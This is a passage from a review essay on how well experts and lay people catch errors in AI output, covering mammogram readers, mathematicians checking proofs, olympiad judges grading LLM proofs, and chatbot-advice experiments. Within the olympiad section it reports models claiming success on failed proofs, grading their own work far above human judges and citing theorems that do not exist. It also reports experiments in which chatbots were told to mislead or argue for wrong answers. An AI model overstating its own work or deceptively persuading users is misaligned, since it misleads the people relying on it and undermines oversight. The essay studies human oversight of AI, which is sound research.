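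The AI label had no significant effect on anyone's diagnoses in the experiment. The radiologists recognized, on average, that the wrong advice was worse, but they still got about half of those cases wrong. Asking experts what they think of a machine's output is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it, because a physician who calls advice poor may still have let it determine where she looked on the X-ray.

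Professionals can also do much worse by not using good advice. Sánchez's review describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through open-ended diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who asked the model the right questions and accepted all its answers would have done far better than either group. The physicians with access may have distrusted good answers, or they may have asked the wrong questions. Being able to recognize a machine's mistakes doesn't help a physician unless she can also recognize when the machine is right and she is wrong.

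## How well do specialists check reasoning step by step?

Most of the professionals described so far judged a verdict that came with little or no reasoning. Mathematicians are a better test of whether training helps people check an argument, because they read proofs as part of their job. Each line of a proof should follow from earlier lines or from established results, so a mathematician who objects can usually point to the line that fails.

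Beginners find it hard to check reasoning step by step. Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments for the claim that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that the students' first verdicts were no better than chance but improved as the interviewer's questions made them reconsider. Weber also describes a study in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason, so counting rejections would overstate how many students found the flaw.

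### What mathematicians do when they read a proof

Proofs leave things out because a complete one would be impractically long. Researchers call the general rule that would justify moving from one line to the next a "warrant". In the coin example, the warrant for the last step is "any coin that contains iron is steel". When a proof omits its warrants, the reader has to decide whether a line needs one, work out what it is, and check whether it is true.

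Weber had eight mathematicians think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory, which none of them researched. Seven first worked out each argument's strategy from its assumptions, then checked it line by line. The first step was sometimes enough to reject an argument. One argument was supposed to show that n is a multiple of 3, but began by writing n as 3m, which assumes the conclusion. A mathematician who noticed this rejected the argument immediately.

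The mathematicians judged 225 claims. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then convinced themselves that the claims were right. They used a small proof of their own in only 15 of these cases, an informal reason in 33 and examples in 19. One mathematician wanted to know whether every whole number is an odd number multiplied by some power of 2 (possibly 1). He tried a few numbers, found no exception and accepted the claim.

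No mathematician would publish a proof that rested on a few examples. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or may have needed only a high degree of confidence to keep reading. Either way, they saved their effort for the claims they doubted. This works well if the claims they doubt are the ones likely to be wrong, but thinking aloud doesn't reveal whether they considered the 122 claims they accepted in silence.

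### Where experts and beginners look

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six short proofs. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. Another was one of Selden and Selden's four arguments, the only one Selden and Selden considered valid.

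| | Mathematicians | First-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the three clearly flawed proofs | 36 of 36 (100%) | 26 of 54 (48%) |
| Rejected the proof that Selden and Selden considered valid | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |

The two groups rejected the valid proof about equally often, so general strictness doesn't seem to explain why the mathematicians rejected every flawed one. But the comparison used only one valid proof, and at least one mathematician objected more to its presentation than to its logic.

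The mathematicians didn't take significantly longer than the students. Both groups spent about six minutes in total looking at formulae, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words around them, which usually show how one line of a proof leads to another. They also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a search for warrants. To test the idea, they examined one proof and counted how often readers looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed a warrant than for steps that didn't, compared with 5.0 more times for students. But six steps in this proof needed a warrant and only two didn't. If the counts are totals, as they appear to be, someone who looked back equally often at every step would also produce a difference, and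 it would be larger for anyone who looked back more in general. The data therefore fit the explanation that experts are more careful in general nearly as well as they fit the idea that experts look for missing warrants.

Mathematicians may not describe accurately how they check proofs. Several in Weber's study said that they read a proof through quickly to get the big picture before checking the details. In the eye-tracking study, however, mathematicians had used half their reading time on average before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. The proofs were short, so there may have been little to scan, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a later eye-movement study, found no evidence that mathematicians skimmed research papers either. Teaching beginners the methods experts say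 they use to catch errors could therefore mean teaching something experts don't do.

### A flawed proof, line by line

The proof that Inglis and Alcock examined in detail claims that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. In slightly shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and call them p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
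2. Multiply them all together and add 4 to get a number a. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
3. Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 too.
4. None of the primes on the list divides a, because each divides the product but not the 4.
5. So a has no prime factor that leaves remainder 1, which contradicts line 3.

A novice would probably spend most of her time on the calculations in lines 2 and 4, which are correct. Line 3 contains nothing to calculate and reads like a textbook fact, so she may accept it and then correctly confirm that line 5 contradicts it. If she already knows the theorem is true, she has even less reason to suspect an error.

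An expert would ask why line 3 should be true, since nothing in line 2 supports it. She might test it on the first few numbers that leave remainder 1 and find that it holds for 5 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. She could also try the construction on a short list of primes. If 5 were the only prime of this kind, a would be 5 + 4 = 9, the same counterexample.

If she tested line 3 only on 13, 17 and 29, it would pass every time, because those numbers are prime. Knowing some number theory can also mislead her. Replacing "remainder 1" with "remainder 3" throughout makes line 3 true, and a well-known proof about primes with remainder 3 depends on that version. A reader who half remembers that proof could easily mistake this one for it. All 12 mathematicians rejected the flawed proof, but eight of the 18 students accepted it.

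### When experts disagree

The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study split six to six over a calculus argument. Some may have missed a mistake that others saw, in which case a short conversation should settle the disagreement. Or they may have read the argument the same way but held it to different standards.

*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis et al., 2013) supports the second explanation. In the study, 109 mathematicians judged whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Those who called it valid usually didn't change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

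One argument in Weber's study went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers in it, and all eight mathematicians knew this. Five still called the argument invalid, two called it valid and one wouldn't decide. They weren't sure whether a student on an introductory course could leave the rule unstated.

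Mathematicians seem to disagree about what counts as a proof only when an argument is unusual or incomplete. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that was a picture, but agreement on the other three arguments was above 98%. If a study scores specialists against a single answer key, some of their "errors" may therefore be disagreements about how much an author has to spell out. This is much less of a concern when the proof contains a false statement.

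### Olympiad judges and machine-written proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad is a competition in which secondary-school students write full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave that year's six problems to 11 language models, and each model tried each problem four times. Each of the four judges had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

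The judges had much better conditions than an ordinary reader. Beforehand, they collected solutions from the mathematics community, checked them, wrote a marking scheme for each problem and practised on problems from the previous year. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven points and explained any partial credit. That came to 132 solutions per judge. For most of the models, the judges didn't know which model had written a solution.

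The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first mistake and classified it as faulty logic, an unproven or false assumption, a hopeless strategy, or a miscalculation. Faulty logic was the most common. Models often checked a pattern in a few small cases and declared that it always held, or called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges couldn't find.

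Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always claimed that they had, with two attempts by OpenAI's o3 the only notable exceptions, so readers could infer almost nothing from a model's claim of success. Models were also unreliable at checking solutions, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. Human judges gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5.

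Expert readers could have particular trouble with steps called "trivial". Four of Weber's eight mathematicians said they were more inclined to assume a dubious claim was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. When a colleague skips a step, they try to fill it in. This is sensible because colleagues seldom call a step trivial unless they can do it. But a specialist who does the same with a language model's argument may supply the missing reasoning herself and credit the model with it.

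The study shows that skilled people can reject bad proofs in large numbers when they have a correct solution, a marking scheme and a second opinion. It doesn't show how many errors the judges missed, because their marks were the standard for everyone else. It also provides little evidence about how well a lone reader can check a new result with nothing to compare it with.

### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

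The scores are out of date. Language models have become much better at mathematics since 2025, so flawed proofs are probably much rarer now. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) report very rapid progress in the models they tested, although the models are still far from solving the hardest tasks.

As models improve, the errors that remain are likely to be harder to spot. Suppose that 40 of 100 proofs contain an obvious error and another ten contain a subtle one. A reader who catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones will catch 39 of the 50 flawed proofs, or 78%. If a better model makes only two obvious errors and five subtle ones in 100 proofs, the same reader, catching each kind at the same rate, will catch an average of 3.3 of the seven, or 47%.

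The olympiad study offers weak evidence that errors do change in this way. The original DeepSeek-R1 model made more calculation mistakes than the other models. The version released in May 2025 scored six times as many points and made no critical miscalculations, so its remaining failures were of other kinds. Calculations are the easiest part of a proof to check mechanically, and the students in the eye-tracking study already gave formulae most of their attention. But this is only one model, and nobody measured how easily readers noticed each kind of mistake.

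Arkoudas and Batzoglou give a reason to think some of the remaining errors are still easy to catch. The models they tested often made an error in a single step of a proof, then rejected that step when given it alone. A person who checks each step separately should be able to see such an error. But the tests used formal logic and had no human readers, so they don't show whether people find the newer errors harder to see.

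### Programmers and researchers

Specialists do worse when they have no marking scheme. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then had 12 programmers compare some of these answers with human ones. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, because it was thorough and well worded.

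The 52% figure applies to a model that is long out of date. The 39% figure is more informative about the readers, but it is rough because there were only 12 of them, and it would probably differ for the errors that current models make.

In a much more recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the reviewers knew the subject about as well as anyone could. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a language model that can run experiments and search the web by itself. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit, plus more for experiments, to write a paper of its own. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference.

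They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method of that type could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The olympiad models made the same mistake when they generalised from a few small cases. The other reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have chosen its experiments after seeing the results.

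The agents' own automated reviews had raised many of the same objections, including the one about generalising from a few failures. But the reviews listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The human reviewers differed mainly in recognising which flaws were fatal.

Two cases can show that the failure happens and that people who have spent months on a question can explain in detail what is wrong with a long technical answer to it, but not how often agents fail or how often experts notice. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Both papers were also bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the automated reviews rejected them for their poor quality or would have rejected any paper. The same is true of the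 human reviewers. Testing this would require including a good paper by an AI agent. A repeat of one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one system.

Ordinary reviewers know less about each paper and have less time. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Reviewers also judge importance and originality, so these disagreements weren't necessarily about errors. Still, the committees agreed much less often than the mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study, who were nearly unanimous about ordinary proofs.

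### Does the skill carry over to another field?

Mathematicians' habit of looking for the unstated assumptions in an argument should be useful in any field, though their stock of counterexamples would not carry over. Suppose an argument says that high cholesterol causes heart disease and that a new drug lowers cholesterol, so the drug will prevent heart attacks. A mathematician with no medical training could see that this assumes a drug that improves the cause will also improve the outcome. She probably wouldn't know that the drug torcetrapib lowered "bad" cholesterol, and that its maker stopped a large trial in 2006 because more patients had died taking it than in the comparison group. A cardiologist might think of that case immediately.

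Weber's mathematicians described something similar within mathematics. One, who works in analysis, said that in his own field he has "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and a sense of which arguments will work. In an unfamiliar field he doesn't trust his intuition and has to check every step. Another said he would probably just believe a proof in a field he didn't know at all, at least if it was in print. So moving to a new field could make a specialist more or less careful, depending on whether she thinks checking is her job.

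These remarks come from interviews, and the eye-tracking study is a reason not to take them at face value. The mathematicians' behavior was slightly more encouraging. None of them specialized in number theory, but they gave reasons for most of their doubts and largely agreed with each other. However, number theory isn't very foreign to a mathematician, and the arguments were at undergraduate level.

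None of these studies compared how well the same specialists judged arguments from inside and outside their field, so whether the skill transfers is almost untested. Cantor and Marsh came closer. Their biology and history students fell for fewer false details in their own subject than in the other one, but those were errors of fact, and spotting them depends on knowledge almost by definition. A proper test would give mathematicians, lawyers and physicians a mix of sound and invalid arguments from all three fields and ask them to identify the step that fails in each invalid one.

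## Does intelligence help, or the willingness to think hard?

A cardiologist's training helps her little in judging a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule. Fluid intelligence and an enjoyment of hard thinking should help with both medicine and tax, if they help at all. They are separate traits, since someone can be quick at unfamiliar problems but not bother to think through a particular one.

The problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) illustrate the difference between intelligence and the willingness to think hard. In a typical one, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. How much is the pen? Most people first think of 20p, but then the notebook would cost £2.20 and the two together £2.40. The correct answer is 10p. Most adults can do this arithmetic, and many who get the problem wrong don't check their first answer.

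### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven problems of this kind in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. For the notebook problem, a faulty reply might explain that taking £2 from £2.20 leaves 20p for the pen. Using the chatbot was optional, and participants typed in their own final answers.

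In Study 1, a laboratory experiment with 359 people, the 121 without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the problems where it had the correct answer and 31.5% where it had the wrong one. Their figures include the nearly half of problems on which they never opened the chat.

When people did open it, they adopted 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the faulty ones. They readily accepted both kinds and were slightly better than chance at telling them apart (d′ of about 0.6).

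Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator, in which people keep thinking about the task. But the experiment recorded people's answers, not how much they thought, so some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems. If the chatbot had no effect when the chat stayed closed, the whole drop comes from the 52.8% of problems on which people opened it, and accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points. So people adopted about 80 of every 100 faulty answers they saw, but they would have got roughly 53 of those 80 problems wrong anyway.

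People who accept a machine's wrong answer would often have given the same answer themselves. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which 455 people answered similar questions without help. They gave the tempting but wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 38%.

In the same study, GPT-4 got 96% of the questions right. Someone who solves fewer than half of such problems alone has good reason to copy a chatbot that accurate. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't know that theirs had been instructed to give wrong answers, so following it was reasonable for many of them. Their failure to check the answers is harder to defend, since checking takes one addition.

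The chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77.0% among those who had it and 65.3% among those who didn't, although about half its answers were wrong. People whose chatbot gave more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### Time limits, money and feedback

In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot for every problem except one, chosen at random. About half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

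Study 3 tested the effect of motivation on 450 people. About half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and got immediate feedback after each problem. When working without the chatbot, they were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for people who got neither money nor feedback.

The table shows what people did with the chatbot's answers when they opened the chat. The d′ values come from each group's pooled percentages.

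| Group | Overrode faulty answers | Overrode correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

People under time pressure overrode correct answers slightly more often than faulty ones. Some of these overrides may be unanswered problems, because Shaw and Nave scored a problem as wrong when time ran out. They found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective about which answers they overrode (p = 0.10).

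Money and feedback had a much clearer effect. They doubled the share of faulty answers that people overrode and made people slightly more likely to accept correct ones, so people didn't just become more suspicious. Even then, people followed 58% of the faulty answers.

The simple model of the mammogram readers assumes that people adopt the advice in a fixed share of cases and otherwise use their own judgement. In Study 3's control group, people were right on 68.5% of problems when the chatbot's answer was correct and on 30.7% when it was faulty, which implies that they adopted its answer 38% of the time and were otherwise right 49% of the time. With money and feedback, people were right on 81.0% and 45.5%, which implies that they adopted its answer 36% of the time and were otherwise right 71% of the time. The model therefore suggests that people with money and feedback relied on the chatbot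 about as much as the control group did, but caught more of its errors because they were much better at solving the problems themselves.

This is the best evidence from the three experiments that willingness matters. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent. The difference must come from the money, which gave people a reason to try, or from the feedback, which also told them when the chatbot had misled them. The experiment can't separate the two.

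### Who followed the wrong answers?

After the problems, participants took a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence and filled in short questionnaires on need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) and trust in AI. The table below shows the odds ratio associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each score. A ratio below 1 means that people with higher scores were less likely to do what the column describes.

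| Trait | Opening the chat (Study 1) | Following a faulty answer once the chat was open (Study 1) | Following a faulty answer instead of correctly overriding it (all studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 4.36 |

The differences in the last column are large. Excluding people who overrode a faulty answer but still got the problem wrong, participants followed 79% of the faulty answers they saw. An odds ratio of 0.37 implies that someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence would follow about 58%, while someone one standard deviation below average would follow about 91%. This conversion is rough and probably exaggerates the gap, because odds ratios from such models tend to be further from 1 than odds ratios calculated from group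 averages.

In Study 1, intelligence and need for cognition seem to have protected people at different points. More intelligent people were much less likely to follow a faulty answer once they had seen it. People with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but once they had, they weren't reliably better at rejecting faulty answers.

People who never open the chat avoid its errors without noticing any. In Studies 2 and 3, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people do without one, whether its answers were right or wrong. They avoided its errors but also went without its help, much as some of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked every answer and others checked none.

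Shaw and Nave report that in Study 2 these independent workers also scored higher on need for cognition (3.57 compared with 3.36), with a p-value below one in a billion. But that test has over 2,000 degrees of freedom for only 485 participants, so each person was apparently counted several times. In a separate regression, the link between need for cognition and using the chatbot was not significant (p = 0.10). Fluid intelligence was almost identical in the two groups.

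Fluid intelligence didn't predict who followed the chatbot's answers in Study 2, but that analysis combined correct and faulty answers. People who are good at telling them apart will follow more of the correct ones and fewer of the faulty ones, and the two effects can cancel out. Trust in AI did predict following in the same analysis, with an odds ratio of about 2.5, as expected if trusting people accept more answers of both kinds. The results of Study 2 are therefore compatible with those of Study 1 if intelligence mainly affects sensitivity and trust mainly affects response bias.

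Trust has the largest odds ratios in the table, but they are the hardest to interpret. As in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their trust after the task, so catching the chatbot's errors could have lowered their ratings. In Study 3, half the participants had even learned from feedback when they were wrong. Trust probably makes people less critical, but some of the correlation must come from people trusting the chatbot less after discovering its errors.

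Some of the apparent benefit of intelligence may come from effort, which also affects scores on the intelligence test. A person who is rushing through an experiment to collect her payment will do badly on a timed test and will also copy the chatbot's answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that people with little motivation may seem to rely too much on AI when they are barely engaging with the task.

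### Noticing a flaw or solving the problem?

Across the three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the faulty answers they saw. They overrode 19.7% and got the problem right, and overrode the other 7.1% but got it wrong. The last column of the traits table compares only the first two outcomes, so it leaves out cases where someone notices the flaw but can't solve the problem, such as when she senses that 20p can't be right, fails to work out the price and guesses 15p.

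Counting only correct overrides could make skill at solving problems look like skill at noticing errors. Suppose two readers each reject 30 out of 100 faulty answers. The first then solves 90% of the problems whose answers she rejected, and the second solves 30%. They end up with 27 and 9 correct overrides, so the odds ratio for the second reader relative to the first is 0.27. The first reader would seem far better at resisting the chatbot, although both rejected the same number of its errors.

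However, failed overrides can't explain all of the 0.37 for fluid intelligence, because only about a quarter of overrides failed. Suppose everyone rejected faulty answers equally often, but people one standard deviation below average failed in half of their overrides and people one standard deviation above never failed. The odds ratio would still be about 0.7 per standard deviation, a weaker effect than 0.37. Besides, the 0.23 from Study 1 counts every override, successful or not, so fluid intelligence does seem to predict rejecting the faulty answer.

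How often overrides fail also depends heavily on conditions. With money and feedback, people correctly overrode 37.1% of the faulty answers and tried but failed to correct about 5%. Under time pressure, they correctly overrode only 6.2% and tried but failed to correct 13.8%. The two time-pressure figures add up to less than the 27.7% in the earlier table, perhaps because the pooled analysis treated unanswered problems differently. Someone with 30 seconds may have time to doubt an answer but not to find a better one, and an analysis that counts only correct answers will miss that doubt.

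A more basic difficulty is that a person can reject a faulty answer without looking at the argument for it. Someone who has already worked out that the pen costs 10p will see that 20p conflicts with her answer, just as the primary pupils who had solved a maths question could easily tell when the robot was wrong. Someone with no answer of her own might put 20p back into the problem, get a total of £2.40 and reject the chatbot's reply. Only the second person has checked the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave analysed final answers, which are the same in both cases if the second person goes on to solve the problem.

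The choice of errors adds to this difficulty, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and overriding them required almost exactly the skill that the CRT measures. People with higher fluid intelligence or need for cognition tend to do better on such problems without a chatbot, so they would have given fewer of its "faulty answers" even if they had ignored it completely.

One of Shaw and Nave's analyses partly avoids this by comparing people's accuracy when the chatbot was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, since being good at the problems should raise both. On average, people's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right. That ratio would be about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, about 13 for someone equally far above average in need for cognition, and about 45 for someone that far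 above average in trust. By this measure, intelligence helps somewhat and need for cognition only a little, and people who score high on either still depend heavily on whether the chatbot is right. The comparison also can't separate the effect of opening the chat less often from the effect of judging its answers better.

A cleaner experiment would collect people's own answers first and then show them errors that nobody finds tempting, such as a pen that costs 75p. It would also let people answer "I don't know", so that those who reject the chatbot's answer but can't replace it can show it. They might not use this option much, because according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to give that answer even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

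### Judging arguments and headlines

In *Better but still biased* (2015), Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from premises. This task is closer to noticing an invalid step than the CRT is, because people evaluate a finished argument and don't have to produce a better one.

Trippas and colleagues studied analytic style, the inclination to reason something through instead of going with a first impression. Earlier research had found that people with more cognitive ability were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions were hard to believe, and had credited that ability. Trippas and colleagues concluded that analytic style was responsible. They argued that these people did better because they were more inclined to start reasoning, not because they reasoned better once they had started.

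If that's right, willingness matters more than the CRT experiments suggest. But the conclusion depends on measuring analytic style and ability separately, which is difficult because researchers often measure style with problems like those in the CRT, and solving these takes some ability as well as the inclination to think. When the measures overlap, a statistical model can misattribute the effect of one to the other. The arguments also came from researchers, so the results don't show how trust or distrust of a machine would affect people's judgments.

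*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis by Sultan, Tump and colleagues, has far more data, from 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true or false. On average, they classified 69% of the true headlines and 67% of the false ones correctly, a d′ of about 0.9.

Sultan and colleagues separately estimated people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (sensitivity) and their tendency to favor one answer regardless of the headline (response bias). People with better analytical thinking skills had higher sensitivity, but they were also more inclined to call any headline false. Both help a person catch false headlines, so a study that counted only correctly identified false headlines would overstate analytical thinkers' ability to tell true from false. More educated people were not significantly better at telling true from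 false, so years of schooling are evidently a poor substitute for measuring how people think.

These results can't show whether ability or willingness matters more, because analytical thinking skills involve both. Headlines also differ from arguments because they have no steps to check, so readers have to judge whether a claim is plausible, often from what they already know about the news.

### Resisting an AI that argues back

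*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test outside the CRT. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the participants were undergraduates and the advisor was usually GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or not.

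Pooling those three experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade. Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition lowered the chance that the advisor would persuade them by 3.9 percentage points. This effect was small compared with those in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and it narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of traits tested (p = 0.054). The corresponding effect on how far people's confidence moved remained significant after the correction (p = 0.009).

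But the analysis controlled for whether the advisor was arguing for the truth and didn't test wrong advice separately. It found that people with a high need for cognition changed their minds less, which could mean that they saw through more bad arguments or that they resisted good ones too. Broader statements about this trait need the same caution. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), for example, states that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to rely on AI too much, citing a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. If they do so because they accept more advice of every kind, they will also reject fewer correct answers.

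Self-rated expertise was even less useful. Students who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers before the conversation but were no harder to persuade during it.

Jones and colleagues collected people's answers first, so they could also look at those who started out right. In this group, confident people were harder to mislead. The AI persuaded an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident, but 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who started out wrong. So people did tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but mostly when they were already sure of the right answer.

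Even people who started with the right answer often gave it up. In the third experiment, the last conversation was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who had received no feedback on the earlier questions changed their answer 44% of the time. Nobody paid the students for accuracy, so some may have given in because nothing was at stake.

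A willingness to think hard could also lead people to reject good output. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* warns that highly motivated users may unnecessarily scrutinise or override a language model's output. In the CRT, a moment's extra thought usually shows that the tempting answer is wrong. But a project plan has no single right answer, and a reader who thinks about it for long enough can object to something in almost any draft.

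## Do people notice flaws in arguments they already agree with?

Some learners in Li and colleagues' statistics experiment checked a chatbot's reply only when it conflicted with what they believed. People who read this way will seldom examine an argument for a conclusion they already accept, even if they could find its flaws and wouldn't mind the effort.

Psychologists have studied this question mostly without chatbots, under two names. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is. Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments by whether they favour one's own side or opinion.

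### Two arguments of the same form

Suppose a reader has to assume that the premises of this argument are true and decide whether the conclusion follows:

> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, since other things, such as coffee, can be addictive, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were addictive, but cheap ones and everything else were not, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

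Now swap "cigarettes" and "addictive things":

> No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

Both arguments have the form "No A are B, some C are B, therefore some A are not C", so both are invalid. But the second is much easier to reject. The reader already believes that cigarettes are addictive, so to find a counterexample she only has to suppose that they are expensive and coffee is cheap. To find one for the first argument, she has to imagine a strange world, and the conclusion gives her no reason to try.

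Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave arguments like these to students in three experiments. Most of the students read the premises inside a short passage about a topic such as smoking or police dogs. The table shows how often the students accepted the conclusion and gives d′ values calculated from the pooled percentages.

| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
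|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| d′, believable conclusions | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| d′, unbelievable conclusions | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Students accepted at least 66% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and at most 13% when it wasn't. Students in Experiment 3 accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even though the instructions stressed that they should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage.

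Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept conclusions they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. In Experiment 1, 22 of the 24 students accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and only six of those 22 mentioned both premises when they explained why, which fits this suggestion. But people can make up a justification after the fact. Evans and colleagues also offered another explanation, that some students may have seen that the premises didn't rule out the conclusion and thought this was enough to accept it.

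Experiment 3 also hints at whether some people are reliably better at this than others. Each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which differed slightly in form. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, nine accepted the other, compared with eight of the 16 who rejected the first. Students who set their beliefs aside once were hardly more likely to do so again, though two answers per person are too few to rule out a stable trait.

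Relying on belief is sometimes reasonable, since a reader who knows that a conclusion is false also knows that the argument has a flaw somewhere. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues go further in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* and question whether psychologists should contrast logic with belief at all. Evans's students were told to consider only whether the conclusion followed, but a chatbot's user has no such instructions and can reasonably look harder at an answer that seems false. However, nothing then prompts her to look for flaws in an argument for something she already believes, even when that belief is wrong.

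### Worse judgement or a different threshold?

For almost three decades, most psychologists took results like these to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued instead that belief changes only how willing people are to call an argument valid (response bias), not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones (sensitivity).

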